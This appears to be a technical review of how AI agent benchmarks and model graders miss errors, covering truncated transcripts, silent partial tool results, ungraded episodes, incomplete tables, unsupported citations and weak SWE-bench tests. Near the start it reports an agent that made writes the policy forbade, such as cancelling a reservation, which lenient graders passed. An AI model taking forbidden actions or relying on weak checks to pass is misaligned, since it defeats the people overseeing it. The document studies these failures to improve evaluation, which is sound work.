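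In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a write it shouldn't have made. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed the episode. It also passed the other ten, as did the version of the grader that had the policy.

The rule caught all 11 episodes because Im counted an episode among them only if a write had occurred in a task that called for none, which is what the rule tests. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the agent's decision about writing to be wrong. The state comparison caught 40 of them, the rule 24 and the model grader eight. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

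### How little the cuts explain

To check whether the limits had hidden the decisive evidence, Im had the same model judge the 120 labelled episodes again with nothing removed. Of the transcripts, 57 were longer than 12,000 characters. The grader changed its verdict on eight episodes, five of them from fail to pass. It passed ten of the 11 forbidden writes instead of all 11, while the grader version with the policy still passed all 11.

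Wrong passes fell from 39.9% of all episodes to 38.5%. Agreement with the human labels rose by two percentage points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to +6.3). Even a 6.3-point gain would be far smaller than the 23-point gap between the model grader and the state comparison, so the shortening explains little of the grader's leniency.

The model and its instructions mattered more. With uncut transcripts, the graders gave these results:

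| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule on writes | 0 | 2 |
| State comparison | 0 | 9 |

The two weaker models were given the policy and the whole conversation but still passed nearly every forbidden write. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all of them once it had the policy, but it also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. Both results suggest that the models had difficulty applying the policy. People find it hard to apply too. The two annotators agreed on whether an agent had complied in only 74% of episodes, even after meeting to align their criteria.

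Removing more of the transcript can make detection impossible, as in Ghafouri's test of judges that saw only an agent's final answer. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) found the same with a simulated support desk, using four types of fault that left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it must have flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because the text it saw was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

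Im's limits removed much less than this. Just over half of the labelled transcripts fit within the 12,000-character limit and lost at most the ends of long tool results.

### Two cuts that did cause wrong verdicts

In the same study, another model checked each proposed write before the agent could make it. It received the policy but only the last 20 messages of the conversation, and at most 800 characters of each. If the resulting text exceeded 6,000 characters, the program kept only the last eight messages.

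In one retail episode, the agent drafted a valid change to an order. The policy allowed the change because the order was still pending, but that status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, and the shortened version sent to the checker left it out. The checker rejected the draft five times, repeatedly objecting that the conversation did not confirm the status. The program then ended the episode without making the change.

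In another episode, five long tool results pushed the text over 6,000 characters. The eight messages that remained didn't include the step where the customer proved their identity. The checker rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, and the agent gave up.

A fixed limit also removes more from some tasks than from others. In retail, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline tasks. The checks also seemed to do the most harm in retail, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Im traced the cause in only these two episodes, so it is unknown how many wrong rejections the cuts caused in total.

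Similar cuts were therefore associated with wrong passes in one place and caused wrong rejections in another. A likely reason is that the checker looked for confirmation of every precondition, so it counted a missing fact against the agent. The grader, by contrast, mostly passed conversations unless something in them looked wrong, so it couldn't catch errors in text that had been cut. To predict which way a cut will bias the scores, a benchmark designer needs to know how the grader treats missing evidence.

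The same fault can affect human labels. While preparing the annotators' files, Im found that the program had cut tool results there too, and regenerated all the files before labelling began.

### Tool results that look complete

The marker in Im's transcripts at least showed the grader where text was missing. Many tools return partial results without a marker. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, calls this a silent failure, in which the call appears to succeed but the result is not sufficient for the task and nothing discloses the limitation. In its example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records".

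*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports several such failures in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the date search fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)", which could be mistaken for the total number of matches. Those 20 were 0.4% of the matches, and they were the first in date order, not a random sample.

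Another tool searched a document for a word. It read only the first million characters of each field but still reported that it had "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In one transcript, the search term began 72 characters after the limit.

Jeffries then gave two coding agents a short prompt for finding such faults in a system's source code. In the archive's software, the agents found a search tool that retrieved five results but returned only three. In Hermes, an open-source agent system, they found a file search that cuts matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. OpenClaw, another open-source system, had a tool that looked only at recent messages and reported older ones as not found. A judge agent with that tool could wrongly conclude that an agent had never sent a message.

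### The same result in two wordings

To measure the effect of such omissions, Jeffries prepared 40 tool results, each in two wordings, one that left out an important fact and a clear one that included it. For the 1920 search, the clear wording stated that the tool was showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents and that the other 4,752 matches were not listed. Three models each answered a question from each wording five times, giving 1,200 answers. Two model graders checked the answers against lists of unsupported claims that Jeffries had written in advance, and a person settled their disagreements.

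In a separate test, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case and asked three models, acting as verifiers, whether the tool's output supported it. Within each case, only the wording of the output changed. The agents' figures below come from the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to adjust the grading, and the verifiers' from all 40.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Agents' unsupported claims, incomplete wording | Agents' unsupported claims, clear wording | False answers accepted, incomplete wording | False answers accepted, clear wording |
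|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a value was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The last row concerns an archive in which nearly every document number was also the valid number of an unrelated scanned page. Users asked for a scan number, and the output contained only a document number. Agents kept presenting the document number as the scan number, even when a label identified it. Jeffries concludes that software should reject the wrong type of number, because clearer wording isn't enough.

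When a verifier accepts the claim that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920, it has read its evidence correctly, since the tool's output seems to support the claim. The error is in the output, and the verifier can't check it against the archive.

A further test separated the effect of missing evidence from the effect of the question put to the verifiers. Two verifiers each judged 46 false answers that agents had written. When they saw only the tool's output, they accepted 96% of the answers if asked whether the output supported the answer and 98% if asked whether the answer was correct. When the missing facts were added, they still accepted 61% under the first question but none under the second, so they needed both the facts and the question about correctness to reject every false answer.

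The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added facts, because the clear wordings often included instructions too, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent. Jeffries built the cases from known faults, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. Each agent also had to answer from one tool result, whereas a deployed agent could search again.

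Agents may be more likely to search again after a shortened tool result if they are told how to narrow the search. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 runs by coding agents and found 518 tool results with a notice that the program had shortened them. When the notice included advice on narrowing the search, the agent did so in its next action 77% of the time, compared with 44% after a notice without advice. Only 50 of the notices lacked advice, and the two kinds may have appeared in different situations, so the advice may not account for the whole difference.

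Saving the full result to a file avoids shortening it, but the reader has to find the relevant part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared saving a simulator's report to a file with pasting it into the conversation up to a fixed length. The agents computed the correct value about as often either way, but they gave it as their answer less often when the report was in a file. The same trade-off applies to a grader that receives a file instead of a shortened text.

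### A data profile that missed 495 empty values

Large tables rarely fit into a model's input, so programs often summarise them first. *Schemas That Hold* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that loads folders of scientific tables into a database. Its models propose the database's structure from a short profile of each file, without seeing the full data. The profile gives the file's row and column counts and a summary of each column, with a label showing whether a statistic covers every row or only a sample.

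One of the files holds protein measurements from COVIDome, a public collection of data on COVID-19. Its profile showed no missing values, but the file has 495. Rankothge and colleagues attribute the error to sampling from large files. They don't state how many rows this file has, how many the program sampled or how it chose them, so the detection formula can't give the chance of this miss.

*Seroconversion stages COVID19 into distinct pathophysiological states* (Galbraith, Kinning and colleagues, 2021) describes protein measurements from 105 people with more than 5,000 reagents, each of which binds a particular target. If the file has one row for each person and reagent, it has about 525,000 rows, and one row in 1,060 has a missing value. A random sample of 100 rows would contain no missing values 91% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none 39% of the time. The program would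 need to sample about 3,200 rows for a 95% chance of including at least one. These rough figures don't apply if the program read the first rows of the file instead of sampling at random.

The label "sample" showed the models that the count was incomplete, but not how far off it could be. If the program had drawn 1,000 rows at random, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.3%, or about 1,600 missing values in a file of this size. Printing that bound beside the zero would have kept a reader from assuming that the column had no missing values.

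The damage was limited in this system because ordinary code reads every row when it loads the data and records empty cells as missing. A grader that relied on the same profile to decide whether an agent's table was complete would have no second check. Rankothge and colleagues suggest profiling every file in full with a fast database program such as DuckDB, which would remove the need for a sample.

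### Episodes that never reached the grader

Sometimes the grader never runs, so it receives no evidence. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes scores for many agents and benchmarks. HAL had run nine models on TAU-bench Airline, a predecessor of the airline tasks in tau2-bench, with two programs around them: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which was meant to work on any benchmark.

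On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent's flexibility greatly reduces its performance.

TAU-bench grades an episode only if it ends with the agent calling certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or with the simulated customer sending a stop signal. The Generalist agent usually finished its work, sent one closing message and exited. The customer often did not reply with the signal, so TAU-bench recorded a score of zero without comparing the database with the reference. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist agent's.

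Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded episodes. Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two programs closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by leaving the data alone. But its accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that do require a change. In 23 ungraded episodes, the agent had made the right change but received a zero.

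The audit had to establish which episodes the grader had reached. HAL's scores didn't show this, so Liu relied on another fault. When the grader runs, it carries out the reference actions in the agent's environment, which adds them to the list of the agent's actions. These additions appeared in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of the records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence. A model grader that read such a record would credit the agent with actions it never took.

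### Why the graded fraction belongs beside the score

If a benchmark counts ungraded episodes as failures, the true score can be anywhere from the published score to that score plus the ungraded share. With a score of 30% and 51% of episodes graded, the range is 30% to 79%. If the benchmark publishes only the 30%, the agent looks weak and readers can't tell that 49% of the episodes were ungraded.

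Counting the ungraded episodes as failures made the score too low, but dropping them would have made it too high. If the same 51% applies to the 41 tasks, Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes, while the replay implies that it succeeded in only about 27% of the ungraded ones. Whether the grader ran depended on how the agent ended the conversation, so the graded episodes were not a random sample.

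*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. The most common practice was to drop such runs without showing a count.

Some recent benchmarks account for unscored runs. *SkillsBench* (2026) states that 78 of its 9,396 trials (0.8%) produced no score and counted as zero, and it lists the causes. If all 78 had succeeded, its overall share of solved tasks would have risen from 39.5% to at most 40.3%. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports the share of planned runs that were scored, which was 100% for its main evaluation. The analysis plan of *AGIBenchmark* (2026) requires a lower and an upper bound for any result with unscorable episodes.

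The last two benchmarks both separate breakdowns in the testing equipment from failures by the agent. An agent that uses up its budget without finishing has failed, and the episode counts as graded. Without this distinction, a benchmark could record an agent's real failures as missing data.

A grader can score a high fraction of runs and still examine the wrong state. Liu used a newer version of the tau2-bench software to regrade four older files of telephone-support tasks. The software misidentified the type of run and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools. The grader still processed the files, but the scores were 59 to 82 points lower than before.

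HAL's maintainers confirmed the missing grades within five weeks of Liu's report. The leaderboard now marks Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, but the archived scores are unchanged.

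## Research reports and result tables: correct rows and missing rows

An agent that gathers information from the web can report something false or leave out something the user asked for. Checking its output can expose false statements, but finding omissions requires an independent list, such as the company register in the earlier example.

### A correct table with a third of its rows missing

Suppose a user asks for every warehouse a company owns, with its opening year and floor area. The reference has six rows, and the agent delivers four of them without a mistake:

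| Warehouse | Opened | Floor area (m²) | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dock | 2004 | 8,200 | yes |
| Mill Lane | 2009 | 5,400 | yes |
| Eastgate | 2012 | 11,000 | yes |
| Harbour | 2015 | 7,600 | yes |
| Old Quarry | 2018 | 3,900 | no |
| Station Road | 2021 | 9,500 | no |

The agent's row precision is 4/4 = 1, because every row it listed is right. Its recall is 4/6 = 0.67, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80. Counting cells instead of rows gives the same scores, since all 12 delivered cells are right and the reference has 18. A judge told to ignore completeness, like the one in AJ-Bench, would find nothing wrong. But the listed floor areas add up to 32,200 m² instead of 45,600 m², which is 29% too low.

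A second agent lists all six warehouses but gives the wrong floor area for two of them. It gets 16 of the 18 cells right, for a cell F1 of 0.89, but only four of the six rows entirely right, for a row F1 of 0.67. The first agent scores higher on rows and the second on cells, but neither table is both complete and correct.

### Comparing every cell with a reference

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks of this kind, half in English and half in Chinese, each with a reference table. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, and its reference table has 533 rows. The tables average 939 values in the English tasks and 2,001 in the Chinese ones.

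A program reads the agent's table and gives it a score of zero if the table can't be parsed or its columns don't correspond to those of the reference. Otherwise, it matches the table's rows to the reference rows by a key, meaning one or more columns that together identify each row. For the concerts, the key is the date. A delivered row with no match in the reference counts as extra, and a reference row with no match in the delivered table counts as missing.

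Each column has its own rule for comparing cells. Code compares exact text, dates, web addresses and numbers, with a small tolerance for rounding. Where correct answers can vary in wording, a model (GPT-4.1 by default) decides whether two values mean the same thing. In the concert task, code checks the date, the tour's name and the country, while the model judges the city and the venue.

The model also helps align the tables by matching column headers and keys that the agent wrote differently from the reference. A mistake at this step can make a whole row count as wrong, while a misjudged venue affects only one cell. For example, if the model doesn't match two names for the same university, the program counts the agent's row as extra and the reference row as missing, even if all the other cells are right.

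The benchmark reports F1 for single cells, F1 for whole rows, and a success rate, the share of tables that match the reference completely. A table of 5,000 values fails if even one is wrong, extra or missing.

To test the grading, people labelled the cells in 200 responses from commercial systems. The pipeline agreed with these labels 97.8% to 98.3% of the time, depending on which of four models was the judge. These figures may be slightly high, because while building the benchmark the researchers revised any task on which automatic and human scores were less than 95% similar. The verdict on a whole table is also less reliable than the agreement on cells suggests. If the pipeline wrongly rejected 2% of correct cells at random, a perfect table of 100 cells would pass only 13% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in the few columns with variable wording, so many tables would have none.

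Agents' recall was lower than their precision throughout. DeepSeek-R1, working alone, had a cell precision of 57% and a cell recall of 37%. A grader that checked only the delivered cells would have reported the 57% precision and missed the low recall. The most successful system, in which OpenAI's o3 directed several agents, completed 5.1% of the tables.

Newer systems do much better on cells, but they still rarely complete a table. OpenRouter runs the same tasks with different search services for its *WideSearch* leaderboard. As of August 2026, the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with up to 25 search turns, had a cell F1 of 84.0% and completed 21 of 100 tables.

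One of the leaderboard's examples shows both kinds of error in one table. The agent had to list clinics near Fresno, California, with five details for each. It found three of the six clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one. Precision was 93%, since 14 of its 15 cells were right, but recall was 47%, since the reference has 30 cells. F1 was 62.2%.

Other tables are nearly complete but full of small mistakes. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of 228 tables, the best agent reached an F1 of 94.6% for identifying which items belong in the table. F1 for entirely correct rows ranged from 16% to 54% across 20 systems, and the strongest got less than a fifth of the tables completely right. An agent might list all 34 elections requested but get one turnout figure or winner's age wrong. A grader that only compared the lists of names would miss these errors.

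Full comparison needs a reference, which takes a lot of work to make. People took 2.3 hours and used 44 web pages per task on average. When ten people each tried two tasks alone, with unlimited time and any tools they wanted, only 20% of their tables were completely right. Wong and colleagues therefore had several annotators search repeatedly and check one another's results. If an error remains in the reference, the comparison will penalise agents that have the right value.

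### A tree of criteria when no reference exists

Some questions have no lasting reference answer because the correct answer changes, for instance when a user wants furniture that a shop currently sells. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) contains 130 tasks, many of this type. It specifies the criteria any correct answer must meet instead of the answer itself. Each task has its own judge agent, a Python script that works through a tree of criteria. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

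The leaves of the tree are yes-or-no checks. One model call extracts details from the agent's answer, such as a product's name, price and web address. Another checks a statement, often against the text and a screenshot of the page the agent cited. The script determines which criteria to check, so the model doesn't choose a sample.

Scores then move up the tree. If a critical criterion fails, its parent scores zero. If all the critical criteria pass, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children's scores, or 1 if it has none. In a task that asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, an answer with three suitable pieces scores 3/5 = 0.6 if the total is within the budget and zero if it isn't. Some criteria also depend on earlier ones. If the agent found the wrong paper, the script doesn't check the first author's email address.

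The task specifies five pieces, so the tree has a place for each, and a missing piece lowers the score. This works only when the designers know how many items to expect. If a user asks for every item of some kind, opening the pages the agent cited can confirm the items it found but will seldom reveal the ones it missed.

To measure the judge's accuracy, a person checked 720 leaf verdicts on 30 answers and disagreed with 35 of the verdicts. A developer then reviewed the disagreements with that person, and they concluded that the person had been wrong in 27 cases. In one more case, two sources gave different years. The remaining seven were the judge's errors, so 99.0% of its verdicts were correct. In four of the seven, the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the program hadn't retrieved. In the other three, the judge had been too strict or too lenient.

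Before the review, the person and the judge agreed 95.1% of the time. The review covered only the disagreements, so it couldn't find mistakes that both had made. Seven wrong leaves could affect up to seven of the 30 answers, so the share of answers with an entirely correct grade may be well below 99%.

### Citation checks

A grader can't align rows in a research report, but it can check the citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked every citation in reports by 14 models, rather than a sample. A parser pairs each sentence with its citations, and a program fetches every cited page and tests whether the link works. A model then judges whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim.

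For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. The share of claims that passed the last check was much lower, ranging from 24% for the weakest model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who spot-checked a report by clicking links would usually find a working page on the right subject and could easily miss when it doesn't support the claim.

The gap widened when agents searched more. As the researchers raised the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

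A failed check doesn't always mean that a claim is false, because the judge also fails a claim if the page doesn't mention it or if the judge is uncertain. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last one. The relevance check reads at most 5,000 characters of each page, so it can miss parts of the sources even when every citation is checked. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they give no error rate in their description of this step. Even if 100 randomly chosen verdicts had all been right, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 3%.

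Other studies also check all the cited claims but differ in how they treat uncited ones. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) extracts every claim and compares it separately with each source cited for it. *ReportBench* (2025) compares every cited statement with its source and has several models vote on the uncited statements. Because writers don't repeat a citation for every sentence, *DEER* (2025) looks for an uncited claim's source elsewhere in the report and checks the claim against it.

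A claim can be true even if its citation is worthless. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in financial reports couldn't be verified from their citations. One report correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. In another case, the report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page, which was real, gave the date as 3 November.

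*CompareDR* (2026) has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Additional sources can count only towards the second verdict. If the program fails to fetch a page, the judge must not treat the failure as a contradiction, and it can answer that the material is insufficient.

None of these citation checks can detect whether the report left out an important finding. The term "claim coverage" can be misleading because in *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) it means the share of the report's sentences whose claims are all supported by their own or nearby citations, so a report that omits half of the relevant research can still score 100%.

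### Criteria for what a report should contain

A rubric can supply the missing list by naming the facts, comparisons and figures a good report must include. Peng and colleagues tested how well models apply such rubrics. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled judgements, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on transcripts of coding agents. Two groups labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81). The researchers then settled the disagreements.

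For a research report, the judge receives the question, the whole report and one criterion, but none of the sources. It can check whether the report contains a required figure, but not whether the figure matches its source. Rubric grading and citation checking therefore cover different errors.

The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the 18 models:

| Judge | Research reports | Agentic coding |
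|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as the human annotators, whose labels had helped determine the final labels. Plain accuracy would have been misleading for coding, where 698 of the 843 criteria were met. A judge that passed every criterion would have been right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

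These judges had all the evidence they needed, because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that depended on outside information. Most errors were of two types. Sometimes a judge passed work that only partly met a criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of diversification, and the judge passed a row that contained other details of the study. In other cases, a judge required something the rubric didn't, such as a particular wording.

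Grading several criteria in one call affected models very differently. On research reports, with two to four criteria per call, the changes for six models ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts, which were about seven times as long, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call and 31 with four, while GLM-5.1 lost 5 with two and 35 with five.

The exact losses are uncertain because this test used only a fifth of the benchmark. If its mix of labels matched the full benchmark's, the test had about 29 unmet coding criteria across four categories. Changing the verdict on one of them could move the overall score by nearly two points.

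### Why a majority vote can't recover unseen evidence

Peng and colleagues also asked the same judge for up to nine verdicts on each criterion and took the majority. This added at most 1.2 points on research reports. On coding transcripts, the largest gain was 4.5 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash with seven votes. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

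Let a be the chance that a single verdict on a given criterion is right. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that a majority of k votes is right, for odd k, is

P(right) = Σ C(k, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(k − j), summed over all j greater than k/2.

If a single verdict has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. If the chance is 20%, these figures are 10% and 2%. Voting makes the judge more likely to give its usual answer, right or wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's usual answer was wrong on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On these, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five 4.4%.

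The published figure for nine votes on these criteria is 0% because the researchers grouped the criteria on which fewer than half of those same nine verdicts were right.

More votes can't reveal an error in rows that none of the graders see. Suppose two runs produce tables with the same first 300 rows, but one table is correct throughout and the other has an error in row 5,000. Graders that read only the first 300 rows receive identical evidence for both runs, so any particular set of votes is equally likely for either run, and no rule for counting the votes can distinguish them.

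Suppose each grader passes a run with these 300 rows 90% of the time. A single grader then fails the faulty run 10% of the time, but only by chance, because it fails the correct run just as often. With nine votes, the majority fails either run about once in a thousand cases. The verdict looks much more reliable, but the extra votes add no information about row 5,000.

Additional graders help if they look at different evidence, but a majority vote is the wrong way to combine their findings. If nine graders each draw their own random sample of 300 rows from a table of 10,000 with one bad row, the chance that at least one of them draws the bad row is 24%, compared with 3% for a single grader. A majority would fail the table only if at least five graders drew that row, which happens about three times in a million. The benefit remains only if the table fails whenever any one grader reports a confirmed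 error.

When different models all have the evidence, a vote among them can also correct misreadings of it. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But none of the three saw the sources for the research reports, so even a unanimous vote couldn't show that a figure in a report matches the page it cites.

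### A fact checker with three searches per fact

A judge with a search tool can look for evidence outside the report, so its designers must decide how much searching to allow. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compares two texts. It first selects which of three tools suit the texts: a fact checker, a program that runs code, and a checker for mathematics. It may call each tool once per text. A final model call uses all the results to pick the better text.

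The fact checker splits a text into single facts and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then searches the web up to three times for each fact by default. This limit does not cap the number of facts, so a longer text gets more searches in total.

The researchers limited the judge because their early prototypes, which left more decisions to the model, had substantial reliability problems with the models then available. A later test also supports this decision. When they gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the fixed procedure, its choices didn't noticeably improve, and with one of the two prompts it often failed to state its choice in the required format.

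The test of the fact checker used 100 pairs of texts, with one to three factual errors planted in one text of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the text without planted errors 63% of the time, and the judge with tools did so 81% of the time. With a more detailed prompt, which had the model write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools and 80% with them, a difference of about two pairs. The more detailed prompt alone therefore achieved most of what the searches did. Human annotators picked the right text 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

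Running code helped much more on difficult programming problems, where agreement with the correct choice rose from 38% to 72% with the detailed prompt. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the detailed prompt without tools did better than every version with tools.

These comparisons test the whole procedure against a judge that doesn't use it, so they don't show how many errors a fourth search would have caught. The planted errors were wrong names, dates and numbers, which a search can contradict. The fact checker searches only for facts that a text states, so it would not look for an important event that both texts left out.

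## Software patches, database queries and GPU code: tests as samples of behaviour

When an agent's output is a program, a benchmark usually grades it by running it on a few inputs. A test suite is therefore also a sample, and it doesn't check the program's behaviour on any other input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and its tests might try ten of them. Programmers choose those ten by judgement rather than at random, so the rule of three gives no bound on how often the function fails on the others.

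Tests are ordinary code, so they can't misinterpret a result the way a grading model can. But they can omit the input on which a program fails, or check for something the task never required. Researchers have measured both faults by grading the same programs first with a benchmark's own tests and then with stronger ones.

### Accepted patches on the full test suite

In SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, the agent doesn't see the tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug, so it can miss a patch that breaks functions covered by the project's other tests.

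Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran those other tests too, on all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three tools. A patch failed if any test passed with the developers' fix but not with the patch. The researchers repeated such tests 20 times with the developers' fix to remove unreliable ones, and ignored tests of coding style.

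| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full suite | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The order of the tools stayed the same. One of the failed patches was for Django, a framework for building websites, and had to encode session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed another test, which checked Django's existing function for decoding that format. The developers had already written this test, so including it would have taken only computing time.

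### New tests for old patches

Even a project's full test suite checks only a sample of a patch's behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which gives a model the agent's patch and the developers' fix and asks it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 accepted patches (29.6%).

A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, because the bug reports didn't specify the behaviour in question. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests.

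One wrong patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject, but the benchmark's tests didn't cover this case.

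Wang and colleagues estimate from the inspected sample that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. When an accepted patch and the developers' fix behaved differently on a new test, two people experienced in software testing decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches in Verified (16%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28%).

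One task was to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had missing values in both x and y, while the new test had them only in x. An accepted patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. The original test never produced lists of different lengths, so it couldn't expose the fault.

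The same study found a fault unrelated to the choice of inputs. SWE-bench uses a program to extract test results from a log, and when an entry ran over two lines, the program often mistook other text for the name of a test. Repairing the program showed that 79 accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite were wrong. Some of these also failed the new tests. Together, the new tests and the repaired program overturned 169 passes in Verified and 176 in Lite.

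The corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite one, mostly among agents with similar scores. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, and devlo had 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of Amazon's passing patches and three of devlo's, which left the two agents tied at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found many more weak tests than UTBoost. It first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to expose them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the Verified tasks, while UTBoost had found inadequate tests in only 5%. A search that finds no weaknesses in a test suite may therefore have missed them.

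The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. With an average loss this large, a lead of one or two points on the original leaderboard is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests derived from one fix can wrongly require other fixes to share its incidental details. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests before the main evaluation, found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed the tests affected. Without that inspection, the stronger suite would have rejected some correct patches while catching incorrect ones that the old tests had passed.

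The original tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

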